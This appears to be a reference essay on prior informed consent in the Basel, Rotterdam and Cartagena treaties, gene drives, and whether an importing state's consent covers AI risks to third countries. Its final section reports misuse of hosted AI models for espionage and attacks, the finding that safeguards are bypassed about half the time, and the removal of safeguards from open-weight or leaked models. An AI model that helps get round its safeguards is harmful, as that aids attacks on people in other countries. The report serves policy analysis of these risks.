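# Importer consent and AI risks borne by other countries

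## What does an importing state's consent do, and whom does it protect?

Prior informed consent is a rule of international environmental law under which a hazardous export may go ahead only after the importing state has learned of the hazard and agreed to receive it. The Basel Convention of 1989 applies the rule to hazardous waste, the Rotterdam Convention of 1998 applies it to certain chemicals and pesticides, and the Cartagena Protocol of 2000 applies it, under the name "advance informed agreement", to living modified organisms such as genetically engineered seed. None of the three covers artificial intelligence, but a company that supplies a powerful AI system abroad can create the situation they deal with, in which one country sends something dangerous and another decides whether to take it.

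Suppose a company in state A offers the government of state B an AI system that is very good at finding weaknesses in software. A's regulator passes on everything it knows about the dangers, B's ministers weigh them against the benefits, and B agrees in writing. A few months later, a criminal group in B uses the system to shut down hospitals in state C, whose consent nobody had asked for.

A is the exporting state, B is the importing state, and C is a third state that may suffer harm from the transfer. A transfer is the supply of an AI system to users in another country. It can be hosted access, where the model stays on the supplier's computers and users reach it over the internet, or a copy of the model that the recipient runs itself. B's agreement surely has some force between A and B, but it is harder to see whether it has any against C. The three treaties are a good place to start because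 they set out in detail what an importing state's agreement permits and who else must be told about it.

### The exports that led to the rule

In the 1970s and 1980s, companies in industrialised countries exported many products that their own governments would not let them sell at home. *Prior Informed Consent* (Mehri, 1988) collects American examples. In April 1977 the US Consumer Product Safety Commission banned children's sleepwear treated with TRIS, a flame retardant that causes cancer. Exports continued for more than a year, and about 2.4 million pieces reached Asia, Africa and South America. The pesticide leptophos, which attacks the nerves, was never registered for use in the United States, yet manufacturers there shipped millions of pounds of it to 50 countries between 1971 and 1976. Egyptian farmers who used it suffered hallucinations and damage to their sight and speech. Companies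 also exported waste once American disposal rules made it expensive to keep at home. One Colorado firm told Sierra Leone's president it would pay $25 million to ship waste there.

Many of the receiving governments lacked the means to judge these goods. The chairman of Malaysia's Pesticides Board said in 1986 that the board had neither the expertise nor the equipment to study the effects of toxic pesticides, and in nine years it had carried out no studies. Mehri quotes a description of agriculture ministries with one or two staff and "nothing but a motorcycle and no fuel". Shops in Thailand sold some restricted pesticides in unlabeled plastic bags to farmers who did not know that American users of the same products had to wear respirators.

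Exporting countries at first responded with notices. Under US law, an exporter of a restricted chemical notified the Environmental Protection Agency, which notified the importing country. Mehri found this close to useless for a weak administration. The notices went to embassies in Washington and seldom reached the officials who could act on them, and the statement that foreign pesticide buyers had to sign often reached local authorities long after the pesticides had arrived. A notice also leaves it to the importing state to act, since the goods arrive unless somebody objects in time.

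The other obvious remedy was for exporting states to ban the trade. Mehri conceded that bans would protect people better, including people whose officials take bribes, but thought them paternalistic, since a country with a different pest problem may reasonably accept a pesticide that another country rejects. Prior informed consent sat between the two. It reverses the presumption, so that nothing moves unless the importing government agrees. Mehri acknowledged that this deliberately sacrifices some safety out of respect for sovereignty, and that the rule works only as well as the officials who apply it. In the Sierra Leone case, the person with the power to consent would have received the offer, while other people would have lived beside the waste.

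Exporting countries did not immediately accept prior informed consent. The seventh draft of a pesticide code at the UN Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) included it, but the drafters removed it from the final 1985 version even though more than a dozen delegations had endorsed it. A voluntary procedure for chemicals came next, followed by binding treaties, the first of which covered waste.

### Basel: consent to each shipment

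The preamble to the Basel Convention recognises every state's sovereign right to keep foreign hazardous waste out of its territory. Article 4 backs that right with duties on exporting states, as set out in InforMEA's *Basel Convention on the Control of Transboundary Movements of Hazardous Wastes* (2025), the consolidated text on a UN treaty portal. If a state has announced an import ban, the other Parties (the states that have joined the treaty) must stop exports to it. If it has not, they must still forbid any shipment unless the importing state consents in writing to that specific import.

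Under Article 6, the exporting state must notify the importing state and any state the shipment will pass through, or require the waste producer or exporter to do so through the exporting state's authorities. The notification must clearly describe how the movement would affect human health and the environment. The importing state then replies in writing. It may consent with or without conditions, refuse, or ask for more information.

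Before the shipment can leave, the exporting state must have both consent and written confirmation that the exporter has a contract with the disposer, the firm that will deal with the waste at its destination, specifying environmentally sound management. A document then travels with the waste, and everyone who takes charge of the waste signs it. The Basel Convention's *Further resources* page describes a last stage after delivery, in which the importer or disposer confirms to the exporting state that disposal has taken place under the terms of the contract. If no confirmation comes, the exporting state's authority has to ask why.

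For regular shipments of the same waste to the same disposer, one notification and one consent can cover up to 12 months. If the contract cannot be carried out and nobody finds another sound way to dispose of the waste, Article 8 obliges the exporting state to ensure that the exporter takes it back, normally within 90 days. Consent obtained by fraud or misrepresentation does not count, and Article 9 treats the shipment as illegal traffic.

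### Rotterdam: one decision for each chemical

Under the Rotterdam Convention, an importing state makes a standing decision on each chemical listed in Annex III, rather than a decision on each consignment. The Rotterdam Convention Secretariat's *Rotterdam Convention on the Prior Informed Consent Procedure for Certain Hazardous Chemicals* (2014) gives two routes onto the list. Either at least two states from different regions report that they have banned or severely restricted a chemical, or a developing country or a country with an economy in transition proposes a pesticide formulation that is causing harm under the conditions in which its people use it. A committee of government experts reviews the case, and the Conference of the Parties, the meeting of all member states, decides by consensus whether to list the chemical.

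Each Party then receives a document explaining the hazard, and Article 10 gives it nine months to answer. It can agree to future imports, refuse them, or agree on conditions, and it can send an interim response if it needs more time. A state that refuses a chemical must refuse it from every source and stop producing it for its own market, so it cannot use the procedure to protect a domestic manufacturer. The treaty's secretariat circulates the answers every six months. Under Article 11, exporting states must make their exporters comply with each answer within six months of learning of it.

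If a Party has sent no decision on a chemical, other Parties may not export the chemical to it unless the chemical is already registered there, there is evidence of earlier use or import and no ban, or the exporter has asked for and received explicit consent. This protection starts six months after the secretariat first reports the missing answer and lasts for one year, after which the treaty no longer restricts the exporter.

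Most Parties to the Rotterdam Convention have not submitted all the import responses due from them. According to the Convention's 63rd *PIC Circular*, 58 Parties have sent every response due for 55 listed chemicals, 109 lack at least one, and ten have never sent any. The lack of administrative capacity that Mehri described in 1988 may explain part of this, though a government can also neglect a form because it has no interest in the chemical.

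Article 12 covers chemicals that the exporting state has banned or severely restricted at home but that are not on the list. The exporting state must notify the importing state before the first export and again before the first export of each calendar year. The importing state has to acknowledge the first notice. If no acknowledgement arrives within 30 days, the exporting state must send a second notice, but it need not wait for the importing state to agree. So for unlisted chemicals, Rotterdam keeps the notice system that prior informed consent was meant to improve on. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin, a reporting service on environmental treaty talks, points out that even for listed chemicals, the consent procedure does not itself ban or restrict anything.

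### Cartagena: consent after a risk assessment

Advance informed agreement applies before the first intentional shipment of a living modified organism for release into the importing state's environment, such as seed for planting. Organisms for food, feed or processing follow a lighter procedure. Organisms for contained use, such as work in a closed laboratory, are exempt from advance informed agreement if that use meets the importing state's standards.

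Articles 7 to 10 of the *Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety to the Convention on Biological Diversity* (Secretariat of the Convention on Biological Diversity, 2000) set out the steps for obtaining consent. The exporting state must notify the importing state in writing, or require the exporter to do so, and its law must require the information to be accurate. The importing state has 90 days to acknowledge the notice and state how it will proceed. It has 270 days from receipt, excluding time spent waiting for more information from the exporter, to approve the import, prohibit it, ask for more information or extend the period. The importing state must give reasons for any decision other than unconditional consent.

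The importing state must base its decision on a scientific risk assessment, which neither Basel nor Rotterdam requires in the same way. It must ensure that the assessment is done, but it may require the exporter to do the work and may make the notifier pay. This partly addresses the problem of the ministry with no fuel for its motorcycle. If there is too little scientific evidence to show how much harm the organism could do, Article 10 still allows the importing state to act to avoid or reduce that harm. The state can also reopen an earlier decision at any time in light of new scientific information.

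Cartagena is stricter than Rotterdam about an importing state's silence. Failing to acknowledge the notice or to decide within 270 days does not imply consent. The state can, however, choose in advance to let its silence count, by telling the exporter in its reply to the notice that the shipment may go ahead after at least 90 days without further written consent.

### What other states receive

All of these steps take place between the exporting and the importing state. The broadest group of states to which Basel gives a role in a shipment is the "States concerned", which Article 2 defines to include the exporting state, the importing state and transit states. States concerned must receive the notification, and a shipment that goes ahead without the consent the treaty requires from any of them is illegal traffic.

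A transit state that has joined the treaty has 60 days to consent, set conditions, refuse or ask for information, and the exporting state may not let the shipment start without its written consent. If the transit state has declared that it does not require written consent for transit, the shipment may go ahead when it has not responded within 60 days. Under the treaty's text, a transit state that has not joined must be notified of the shipment but cannot stop it. Article 7 extends to such states only the first paragraph of Article 6, which contains the duty to notify, and the paragraph on transit consent refers to a transit state "which is a Party". *Basel, Rotterdam and Stockholm Conventions*, a chapter by Taoufiq-Cailliau, a legal officer at the treaties' secretariat, nonetheless suggests that these states may also refuse, citing Article 7.

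Governments also disagree about when a shipment passes "through" a country. *Information on approaches by Member States on issues related to the transit* (2025), a compilation of answers from European Union members, covers ships that carry waste across a state's territorial waters without calling at a port. Of the 21 coastal members that answered, only Lithuania and Spain regard themselves as transit states in that case. All 21 do if the ship calls at one of their ports, even if the waste stays in the hold. Six EU members never issue written consent to transit. The Basel Convention's compliance committee sent all Parties a questionnaire on the same point in 2021, and the Convention's *Transit transboundary movements* page records 53 replies. The guidance that followed in 2022 set out the various definitions in use.

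The other two treaties give transit states less. Rotterdam's definition of export and import excludes mere transit, and a state that wants information about listed chemicals crossing its territory can only report that need to the secretariat, which tells the other Parties. Cartagena exempts organisms in transit from advance informed agreement, although a transit state keeps whatever right it has to regulate transport through its territory.

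Even Basel's generous version of transit consent depends on the route of the goods, not on where the harm may spread. Suppose a lorry is carrying waste solvent to an incinerator in B, a few kilometres upwind of the border with C. C can refuse the shipment if the lorry is to pass through its territory, even though the drums would stay sealed and the crossing would take an hour. On any other route C has no say, though its people may breathe the smoke. The same is true of a state downstream of a leaking disposal site.

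C does get some protection from a different part of the treaty. Basel defines environmentally sound management as taking all practicable steps to protect human health and the environment from the effects of the waste, and does not limit this to effects within the importing state. The exporting state must not allow an export if it has reason to believe that the waste will not be managed this way, and the importing state must prevent the import on the same ground. Article 4(10) adds that the state where the waste arose may not "under any circumstances" transfer its duty to require sound management to the states of import or transit. B's consent therefore does not release A from its duty. If A has reason to believe that the incinerator in B has no working filters, A must refuse the shipment even if B wants it, and C benefits from the refusal.

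A and B decide without C whether the filters are good enough, and both may have commercial reasons to think they are. A 1987 draft agreement on waste from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich economies, addressed C's interest more directly. Mehri lists four grounds on which the draft let an exporting state stop a shipment after the importing state had agreed. One was that the operation was likely to cause significant damage to nations outside the importing country. Articles 4 and 6 of Basel contain no ground in those words. Even the OECD draft left it to the exporting state to act on the third state's behalf.

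The Basel Convention prohibits some hazardous-waste exports regardless of any state's consent. Its Parties agree not to allow exports for disposal south of 60° South, the Antarctic area. For the Parties it binds, an amendment in force since 2019 also bans exports from OECD and EU countries and Liechtenstein to all other states. These bans may well spare third states some harm, but they give no one else a say over the shipments that remain lawful.

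Two provisions in Article 13 of the Basel Convention, in InforMEA's text, mention states that are merely at risk. If an accident during transport or disposal is likely to endanger people or the environment in other states, Parties that know of it must ensure that those states are told immediately. By then the shipment has left and the harm may be under way. Under the other provision, which applies earlier, a Party that thinks a shipment may affect its environment can ask for copies of the notification and the reply to be sent to the treaty's secretariat. This is the closest that Basel comes to recognising C before anything has gone wrong, but it only creates a record. Asking for copies does not make C a "state concerned", and the shipment need not wait for C. Cartagena imposes a comparable duty to warn and consult states that an organism may reach by accident, which matters most for organisms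 that spread by themselves.

### Where the risk stays

Requiring only the importing state's consent makes sense if the risk stays roughly where the goods go. The government that answers the notification then also governs the people at risk. It can inspect the site, set conditions and treat the injured, and if it decides badly, the people with a grievance are its own citizens. Requiring others to consent too would add delay and protect hardly anyone. The Cartagena Protocol comes close to stating this assumption about where the risk falls. Its article on scientific uncertainty refers to adverse effects "in the Party of import", and its article on risk management requires measures to prevent harm "within the territory of the Party of import".

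The assumption was sound for much of the trade that prompted the treaties. Paraquat poisoned workers in Malaysia who were spraying it there. In August 2006, toxic waste from the *Probo Koala*, a ship chartered by a private trading company, ended up at several sites in Abidjan, Côte d'Ivoire. Taoufiq-Cailliau reports that tens of thousands of residents sought medical attention and that people reportedly died. The victims lived in the city where the waste had come ashore. The assumption is easiest to defend for a sealed landfill on dry ground, far from any border, as long as the seal holds.

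The assumption fails when the hazard can leave the importing state by air or water. Burning waste sends part of it into the atmosphere, and a dump beside an international river can poison a town in the next country. Whether that happens depends on the site and how well the operator runs it, so the duty of sound management protects a third state more than the consent procedure does. But no operator can prevent some chemicals from spreading. Persistent organic pollutants last for years, build up in living things and travel long distances, so a farmer who sprays one in B may contaminate fish that people eat far away. States concluded a separate treaty for these pollutants, the Stockholm Convention, which bans or restricts their production and use as well as trade in them.

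A hazard can also leave an importing state through its exports. In the mid-1980s the Netherlands ran a voluntary consent scheme for chemicals, and the oil company Shell used it to ask about the pesticides aldrin and dieldrin. One importing country replied that it would accept no more of either. According to Mehri, it feared that industrialised countries would reject its crops because of the residues. Buyers in those countries had no role in the procedure, but they influenced the answer because they could refuse the food. A third state with nothing to refuse would not have had that influence.

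Buyers can also resell goods abroad. When Congress allowed American companies to export unapproved drugs to 21 countries in 1986, critics warned that some of those countries could not keep the drugs within their borders, and that the drugs might reach poorer countries or return to the United States. Under American consumer product law, the Consumer Product Safety Commission could already stop an export if the product posed an unreasonable risk to people living in the United States, for instance by being imported again, but it had no power to stop an export on the grounds that the product might move from the buyer's country to a third country.

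## What happens to importer consent when a modified organism can spread by itself?

An engineered gene drive is a genetic modification that an organism passes on to more of its offspring than ordinary inheritance allows, so a small release can alter or wipe out a wild population. Much of the research concerns the mosquitoes that carry malaria, and in New Zealand the possible targets include possums, stoats and rats. A mosquito with a gene drive is a living modified organism, so the Cartagena Protocol covers it. The Protocol's member states have therefore had to deal with the possibility that one country may agree to release an organism that then spreads to neighbours that haven't agreed.

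### How a drive crosses a border

Animals carry most genes in two copies and pass on one of the two at random. If a mosquito has a modified gene on only one of its paired chromosomes and mates with a wild mosquito, about half of their offspring inherit it. If 1% of a large population carries such a gene, and the gene neither helps nor harms its carriers, about 1% will still carry it ten generations later.

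With a strong drive, nearly all the offspring inherit the gene. The usual design uses CRISPR, a gene-editing tool. In the cells that produce eggs and sperm, the drive makes an enzyme that cuts the other chromosome at the matching spot. The cell repairs the cut by copying from the chromosome that carries the drive, so both chromosomes then have the drive.

If the drive worked perfectly, a mosquito would lack it only if neither parent had it. With random mating, a non-carrier share of *n* would become *n*² in the next generation, *n*⁴ in the one after that, and so on. If we again start with 1% carriers, *n* is 0.99. Just over a quarter of the population would carry the drive after five generations, 92% after eight, and more than 99% after nine. Malaria mosquitoes can go through ten generations in about a year.

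Real drives spread less effectively than this. Carriers may be less healthy than other mosquitoes, and a mutation at the cutting site can make a chromosome resistant to the drive. But a strong drive can spread even when it damages the population. In 2018, researchers at Imperial College London put a drive that disrupts female fertility into caged malaria mosquitoes, and the caged populations died out within seven to eleven generations.

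Mosquitoes can carry a gene drive across a border by flying, drifting on the wind or travelling in vehicles, and a few carriers can start the same growth in the next country. In *Biosafety Protocol's guidance on LMOs containing engineered gene drives welcomed*, a report for the advocacy organisation Third World Network, Sirinathsinghji and Lim (2024) contrast drives with the modified crops that make up most releases so far. Farmers harvest those crops every year and regulators treat any spread as a risk to prevent, whereas the developer of a drive wants it to spread and persist. They therefore regard movement of gene drives across borders as nearly inevitable.

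That is too strong for some designs. Developers are also working on drives that fade after a number of generations, or that spread only once carriers exceed a certain share of the population, and these might stay local. How many countries a release concerns therefore depends partly on a technical choice by the developer, who may not work in any of them.

### What the Cartagena Protocol gives a neighbour

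Suppose a laboratory in state A sends mosquitoes carrying a gene drive to state B for release near B's border with state C. Advance informed agreement applies to the shipment, so B can refuse it, but C cannot. If B's own scientists made the mosquitoes, there is no import, so the procedure does not apply.

C might argue that it is an importing state too. Advance informed agreement covers the first "intentional transboundary movement" of an organism for release, and B knows that the mosquitoes will cross into C and may even hope that they do. If that makes the crossing intentional, C should have the same right to refuse as B. But the Protocol defines an exporter as someone who arranges for an organism to be exported, and nobody arranges for the mosquitoes to fly into C. The definition of an unintentional movement that the member states agreed in 2016 does not settle the question either, because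 it describes an organism that has "inadvertently" crossed a border, and that word does not fit well when everyone expected the crossing.

Article 17, on unintentional movements, fits the situation more easily but gives C much less. It applies when a state knows of an occurrence under its jurisdiction that leads to a release, if the organism may cross a border and is likely to have significant adverse effects on biological diversity, taking risks to human health into account. That state must notify affected or potentially affected states as soon as it knows. The notice should describe the organism, the circumstances and date of the release, the possible harm and any available ways to manage it. The state must also consult those states immediately, so that they can decide how to respond and take emergency measures if necessary.

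These duties suit an escape from a laboratory better than a planned release. C learns what is coming and can prepare for it, but B does not have to wait for C's answer or act on it. B also makes the first judgement about the likely harm. A health ministry that expects its mosquitoes to save lives on both sides of the border may sincerely conclude that significant harm is not likely, and on that view Article 17 would not require it to tell C anything.

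Article 16 looks more protective because it requires each member state to take appropriate measures to prevent unintentional movements across borders. For a gene drive that will spread wherever its host species lives, the only fully effective measure may be not to release it. Member states have not read the article as requiring that, and the only measure it names is a risk assessment before the first release.

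After a drive release, even B's own consent loses much of its value, because the right to reopen its decision is useful only while B can still do something about the organism. In August 2025 the government of Burkina Faso halted the work of Target Malaria, a research project that had released modified mosquitoes there days earlier. Those mosquitoes had no drive, so the modification could be expected to dwindle without further releases. If they had carried a strong drive, the order might have come too late to stop the modification from spreading in Burkina Faso and its six neighbours.

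The Nagoya–Kuala Lumpur Supplementary Protocol on Liability and Redress, adopted in 2010 and in force since 2018, deals with damage after it has happened. It covers damage from unintentional movements as well as from authorised shipments. Member states must require the "operator", meaning whoever controls the organism, to report significant damage to biodiversity, assess it and take steps to contain or repair it. If the operator does nothing, the authorities may do the work and recover the cost. Each country decides under its own law who counts as the operator and whether victims can sue for compensation.

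This gives C only limited help. C's authorities may have to pursue a research institute in another country, and the treaty's preferred remedy is to return the environment to its earlier condition or the nearest equivalent. If a gene drive has removed a species from C, there may be no surviving organisms from which to restore it.

### The case for collective consent

The Sustainability Council, a New Zealand research and advocacy group, studied this gap in its 2018 report *A Constitutional Moment*. The report's main finding is that a release would need the "collective consent" of all the countries it affects. New Zealand could not make that decision alone without serious consequences for its foreign relations.

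New Zealanders regard the possum as a pest, but it is native to Australia, which protects it. The New Zealand Law Foundation's *Gene Drive study finds International Agreements and Domestic Laws inadequate* (2018), a summary by the body that paid for the research, notes that scientists expect a gene drive released against New Zealand's possums to reach Australia eventually. Australia has not joined the Cartagena Protocol, but Article 17 of the protocol also covers movements to non-member states. New Zealand might therefore have to warn Australia, but it would not have to ask for Australia's consent.

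A gene drive released abroad might also harm New Zealand by wiping out a species that its farms or ecosystems depend on. The study therefore recommended a "constraint period" in which New Zealand would permit no releases until adequate international rules existed, in the hope that other countries would do the same. One reason it gave for acting quickly was that developers themselves acknowledged that even small field trials carried regional or possibly global risks. Under the Cartagena Protocol, a country usually learns from a trial before deciding about wider use, but a strong drive may already spread widely during the trial.

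Sirinathsinghji and Lim reach a similar view of the existing procedures by considering the biology. They argue that self-spread "fundamentally challenges current consent procedures" because the organism will reach people nobody consulted, and no one has a proven way to recall it. In a separate report on risk assessment, Third World Network adds that regulators developed most of their methods for crops grown on land. A neighbour asked to rely on B's assessment may therefore be trusting a method that B's scientists had to adapt as they went along.

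The case for collective consent rests on the same reason as the case for asking B. B has a say because its people and environment are exposed to the organism, and the release of a strong drive exposes C's people and environment in the same way. It would be arbitrary to require consent for mosquitoes that are shipped into a country but not for those that fly in. The argument is weaker for a drive that is likely to fade before it reaches C, and it does not establish how to count the affected states or what to do if one of them refuses.

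### Malaria and the cost of refusing

Several African governments and many malaria researchers have opposed restrictive language on gene drives in the biodiversity talks because delay also leads to deaths. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, whose members include governments and private organisations, voted down a moratorium at its 2025 congress in Abu Dhabi. In The Ghana Report's *IUCN Abu Dhabi Congress Sets New Course*, Yacine Djibo, who heads the health advocacy group Speak Up Africa, says that malaria kills a child in Africa nearly every minute and welcomes a decision that "keeps all potential options on the table".

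If C vetoes a release in B, people in B remain exposed to malaria, a risk they never agreed to bear for C's sake. Mosquitoes also carry the parasite across borders, so the veto may keep the disease circulating in other countries too. A rule that counts only the risks of a release would leave out these risks of blocking one.

This does not mean C should have no say. Malaria is a reason to oppose a moratorium, which would stop a release even if every country in the region wanted it. It is a weaker reason to oppose asking neighbouring countries for consent, especially as they have malaria too and may well agree. Supporters of the technology also accept that governments need a basis for agreeing. According to Think Global Health's *As Malaria Spreads, Africa Needs Data on Gene-Edited Mosquitos*, drives could transform the response to the disease, but countries need evidence to weigh the benefits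 against the risks.

Another reply is that governments have long let living things cross borders. Biological control means releasing a pest's natural enemy, such as a parasitic wasp, and leaving it to breed and spread. In 1981 researchers in Nigeria released a South American wasp against the cassava mealybug, an insect that was ruining a staple crop. The wasp became established across much of Africa's cassava belt through further releases and its own flight. The programme is widely regarded as one of the great successes of biological control, and it did not require giving a veto to every country the wasp could reach.

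The precedent shows that releasing an organism that spreads has not normally required collective consent, and that waiting for consent could have done great harm. But biological control has also harmed countries that had no part in the decision. The cactus moth, released on the Caribbean island of Nevis in 1957 to eat prickly pears, had reached Florida by 1989, where it attacks native cacti. Mexico, which grows prickly pears for food, has had to fight off incursions. The moth had worked well in Australia, where prickly pears were foreign weeds. Whether its arrival was a benefit or a disaster depended on what the receiving country valued, which C's government knows better than B's.

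### What governments decided from 2018 to 2026

In November 2018, the member states of the Convention on Biological Diversity, the parent treaty of the Cartagena Protocol, made the first major decision on gene drive releases. Decision 14/19 calls on governments to consider releasing organisms with engineered gene drives, even for experiments, only if they have carried out a sound risk assessment for the particular case and have measures in place to avoid or reduce harm. Where appropriate, they should also have sought or obtained the free, prior and informed consent, or its national equivalent, of "potentially affected indigenous peoples and local communities".

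People on both sides said the decision favored them. Grens, reporting for the magazine *The Scientist*, found that some read it as permission to go ahead with releases and others as a restriction. Both readings have some basis, since the decision rejected a ban but set conditions for even the smallest field trial.

The third condition comes closer than anything else in these decisions to giving outsiders a right of consent. Its wording does not limit "potentially affected" communities to the releasing country, so a village in C could qualify. But the condition applies in accordance with national circumstances and legislation, and B's legislation is unlikely to give its officials a way to seek consent from a village in another country. A community's consent is also different from its government's. And a decision that "calls upon" governments to act does not legally bind them.

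Cartagena's members took up risk assessment next. In 2022 they set up an expert group to write guidance on gene drives, and in 2024 they considered the guidance at a meeting in Cali, Colombia. Sirinathsinghji and Lim report that most members wanted to "endorse" it and others only to "acknowledge" it, so they settled on "welcome". The decision, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Risk assessment and risk management* (2024), calls the guidance voluntary and invites governments to use it and report on their experience, but contains no rule on consent.

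Critics and supporters disagreed about the method in the guidance. Under it, assessors identify and examine the "pathways to harm", the steps by which an organism could damage something worth protecting. Sirinathsinghji and Lim object that this narrows the inquiry, reduces the data that developers must supply and does not address the main worry, uncontrolled spread. They also report that one member of the expert group, who had argued for the method and led early drafting on mosquitoes, was affiliated with an organisation managing a relevant research project. The Outreach Network for Gene Drive Research, a coalition that favours the research, calls the guidance balanced in its *CBD COP 16 Outcome statement* (2024) and approves of the provision for weighing benefits to health. C has an interest in this dispute because a better assessment in B makes a bad release less likely, but B makes the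 decision under either method.

At the next meetings, in Yerevan, Armenia, in October 2026, governments adopted decisions on risk assessment of living modified organisms and on synthetic biology, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's press release *UN Biodiversity Conference charts Yerevan Pathway to accelerate global action for nature* (2026). The press release doesn't give the terms of the decisions. The drafts that went to Yerevan give a better idea of what the governments were negotiating over.

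The Convention on Biological Diversity's draft *Risk assessment and risk management of living modified organisms* (2025) proposed at most two further sets of voluntary guidance, on subjects such as modified fish, algae or microorganisms. It also proposed that the secretariat keep collecting experience with the gene drive guidance. None of its provisions would have required a neighbouring country's consent. Most of its paragraphs were in square brackets, which mark wording that governments have not agreed.

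The other draft, the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Synthetic biology* (2026), left open whether to "remind" or "urge" governments to take a precautionary approach, and whether to set up a new expert group. One proposed subject for that group was the use of artificial intelligence in biology. The draft's voluntary action plan lists the consent of indigenous peoples and local communities among its guiding principles, again subject to national circumstances. The operative paragraphs give neighbouring states no right to consent. Third World Network reported after the August talks that major differences remained and that much of the discussion would move to Yerevan.

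As far as the published record shows, neither the Convention nor the Protocol requires a state to obtain its neighbours' consent before it releases a gene drive. A decision in Yerevan could have urged governments to ask, but a binding right to refuse would need an amendment or a new treaty, and either would bind only the states that ratified it. Article 14 of the Protocol allows groups of states to make their own agreements, provided these do not lower the level of protection. Countries that share a mosquito population could use it to promise one another that none will release a drive alone. They may not have long to do so. *Malaria control*, a November 2026 explainer on the science news site SciDev.Net, describes gene drive research as nearing Africa while it is still unsettled who controls its risks, rules and use.

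### How far the parallel with AI holds

A gene drive and a powerful AI system can both harm C after B has agreed to receive them. Once someone has released a drive, it crosses the border by ordinary breeding, whatever anyone in B does next. In the hospital attack that opened this reference, the AI system reached C because criminals in B chose to use it there. B's government can police criminals to some extent, but it has no such control over mosquitoes. However, a drive can spread only where its host species lives, so one can list the states that ought to be asked for consent, whereas an attack over the internet can reach nearly any country.

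Whether a transfer can be undone depends largely on its form. With hosted access, the supplier in A can cut off a user or shut down the service, but no developer can do the same to a gene drive in a wild population. Supplying a copy of the model is closer to releasing a gene drive, because once people in B have passed copies on, neither A nor B can be sure of getting them all back. If B later withdrew its consent, that would change little.

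Gene drives and AI systems also differ in who benefits. A drive that works against malaria brings C a benefit as well as a risk, because the mosquitoes that cross the border should transmit less disease there too. That gives C a reason to agree and makes B's decision to go ahead alone somewhat easier to defend. An AI system supplied to B mostly benefits its users in B, and C may get nothing from the transfer except the danger. The possum drive is a closer comparison to AI, since New Zealand would be rid of a pest and Australia could lose a native animal that it protects.

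## Which AI risks reach countries outside the transfer?

Some harms from an imported AI system fall mainly on people in the importing state, B. B's welfare office might use the system to check claims and wrongly cut off thousands of families, or B's banks might use it to replace their call-centre staff. These people live in B, and B's government can stop the welfare office or pay for retraining. Its consent covers these harms much as it covers a well-sealed landfill. A government that wants AI to watch its critics is a poor judge of the critics' interests, but asking a country outside the transfer, C, for consent would not help them much.

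A harm can involve several countries without having victims in a third state. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, calls an AI harm cross-border if its effects, scale or causes extend beyond one state. In one of Tran's examples, a Southeast Asian company builds a medical chatbot on an openly available American model, and the chatbot gives people wrong health information. It may be hard to decide what the American developer owes them. But if they all live in the importing state, its government was able to weigh the risk on their behalf.

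C has more to fear from four other possibilities. B's users may attack it over the internet, or someone in B may use the system to help make a biological weapon. A copy of the model may leak out of B, or the system may do something its operators in B never intended. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI's Deadliest Risks* (2026), a commentary from a Geneva security-policy centre, finds similar concerns recurring in both governments' policies: cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and loss of control. It adds mass persuasion, which could reach C's voters through propaganda that B's users write and post online.

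### Attacks by the recipient's users

An attacker in B needs only an internet connection to reach C. The model can stay on the supplier's computers in A while the attacker uses it to find weak points in C's networks, write tools to break in and sort through the stolen data.

*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (Anthropic, 2025) describes an operation that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, detected in September 2025 and attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The company called it the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mainly by AI (Smith, *Fortune*, 2025).

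A later report, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), shows more clearly where victims were. It covers activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. One group, which Anthropic links to Russian espionage, used Claude to automate much of its work, including rebuilding its malware whenever security products detected it. The group targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe, with others in the Middle East and Asia. It also stole more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

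Criminals also used Claude. One group broke into a software provider and extracted data belonging to about 200 of its customers, so an attack on a company in one country could harm organisations in any country where it had customers. In another case, attackers stole a victim's access key for an AI service and used it for about three weeks against other organisations, including a French retail chain. A supplier may therefore approve a respectable customer in B and end up serving someone who has stolen that customer's key.

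These cases show that hosted AI has helped people attack victims in several countries. They don't show how common such attacks are, because Anthropic chose the most notable cases and says they are not typical. They also don't show how much the same groups would have achieved without AI. Anthropic found no malicious cyber activity on its most capable models, Claude Fable and Claude Mythos, so estimates of what attackers could do with them are still forecasts.

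*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026) is the main international survey of the evidence. More than 100 experts contributed, and 29 countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU nominated members of its advisory panel. It reviews existing research, so it could not include most of what happened in 2026. A briefing with the same title (Fattahi, 2026) highlights the report's finding that AI agents had reached the top 5% in cybersecurity competitions. Agents are AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps, using tools such as a web browser. Competitions measure skill at set problems, but real attackers also have to choose targets and avoid capture.

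Suppliers try to block such uses with safeguards, including filters that detect dangerous requests. These help, but the second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) found that sophisticated attackers with ten attempts could still get past safeguards about half the time.

### Biological weapons and leaked copies

Someone in B could use the AI system to help design or produce a biological weapon and then release it. If the weapon were a contagious pathogen, travellers could carry it to C. Like a gene drive, it would then keep spreading even if B wanted to stop it. An attack with a poison or a non-contagious germ would be easier to contain because the attacker would have to take the material to each target.

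The evidence on biological misuse is much thinner than for cyberattacks. Fattahi reports the international survey's finding that 23% of high-performing biological AI tools have potential for misuse. That is a judgement about the tools and does not give the chance that someone will obtain the materials, master the laboratory work and carry out an attack. Anthropic lists biological misuse among the kinds of activity it disrupted, so the concern isn't purely theoretical, but an AI-assisted pandemic remains a forecast. Governments take it seriously anyway because its possible scale means C could be almost any country.

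A leaked model could cause harm by all the other routes from a new country. If B runs its own copy, it holds the model's weights, the numbers learned in training that determine how the model behaves. A thief or disloyal employee who copies the weights can run the model in a fourth country, where neither A's company nor B's police can supervise it.

Open-weight models, which developers publish for anyone to download, give some idea of what would follow if a model were stolen. Intelligibberish's *700 Million Weekly Users, 30 Countries, and a Warning* (2026), a summary of the 2026 international report, says that developers cannot recall these models and that people with technical access can remove their safeguards. IISD, a sustainable-development institute, notes the report's finding that misuse of open-weight models is especially hard to prevent and trace. Fewer people would have a stolen model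 at first, but they would be just as free to remove its safeguards and keep using it.

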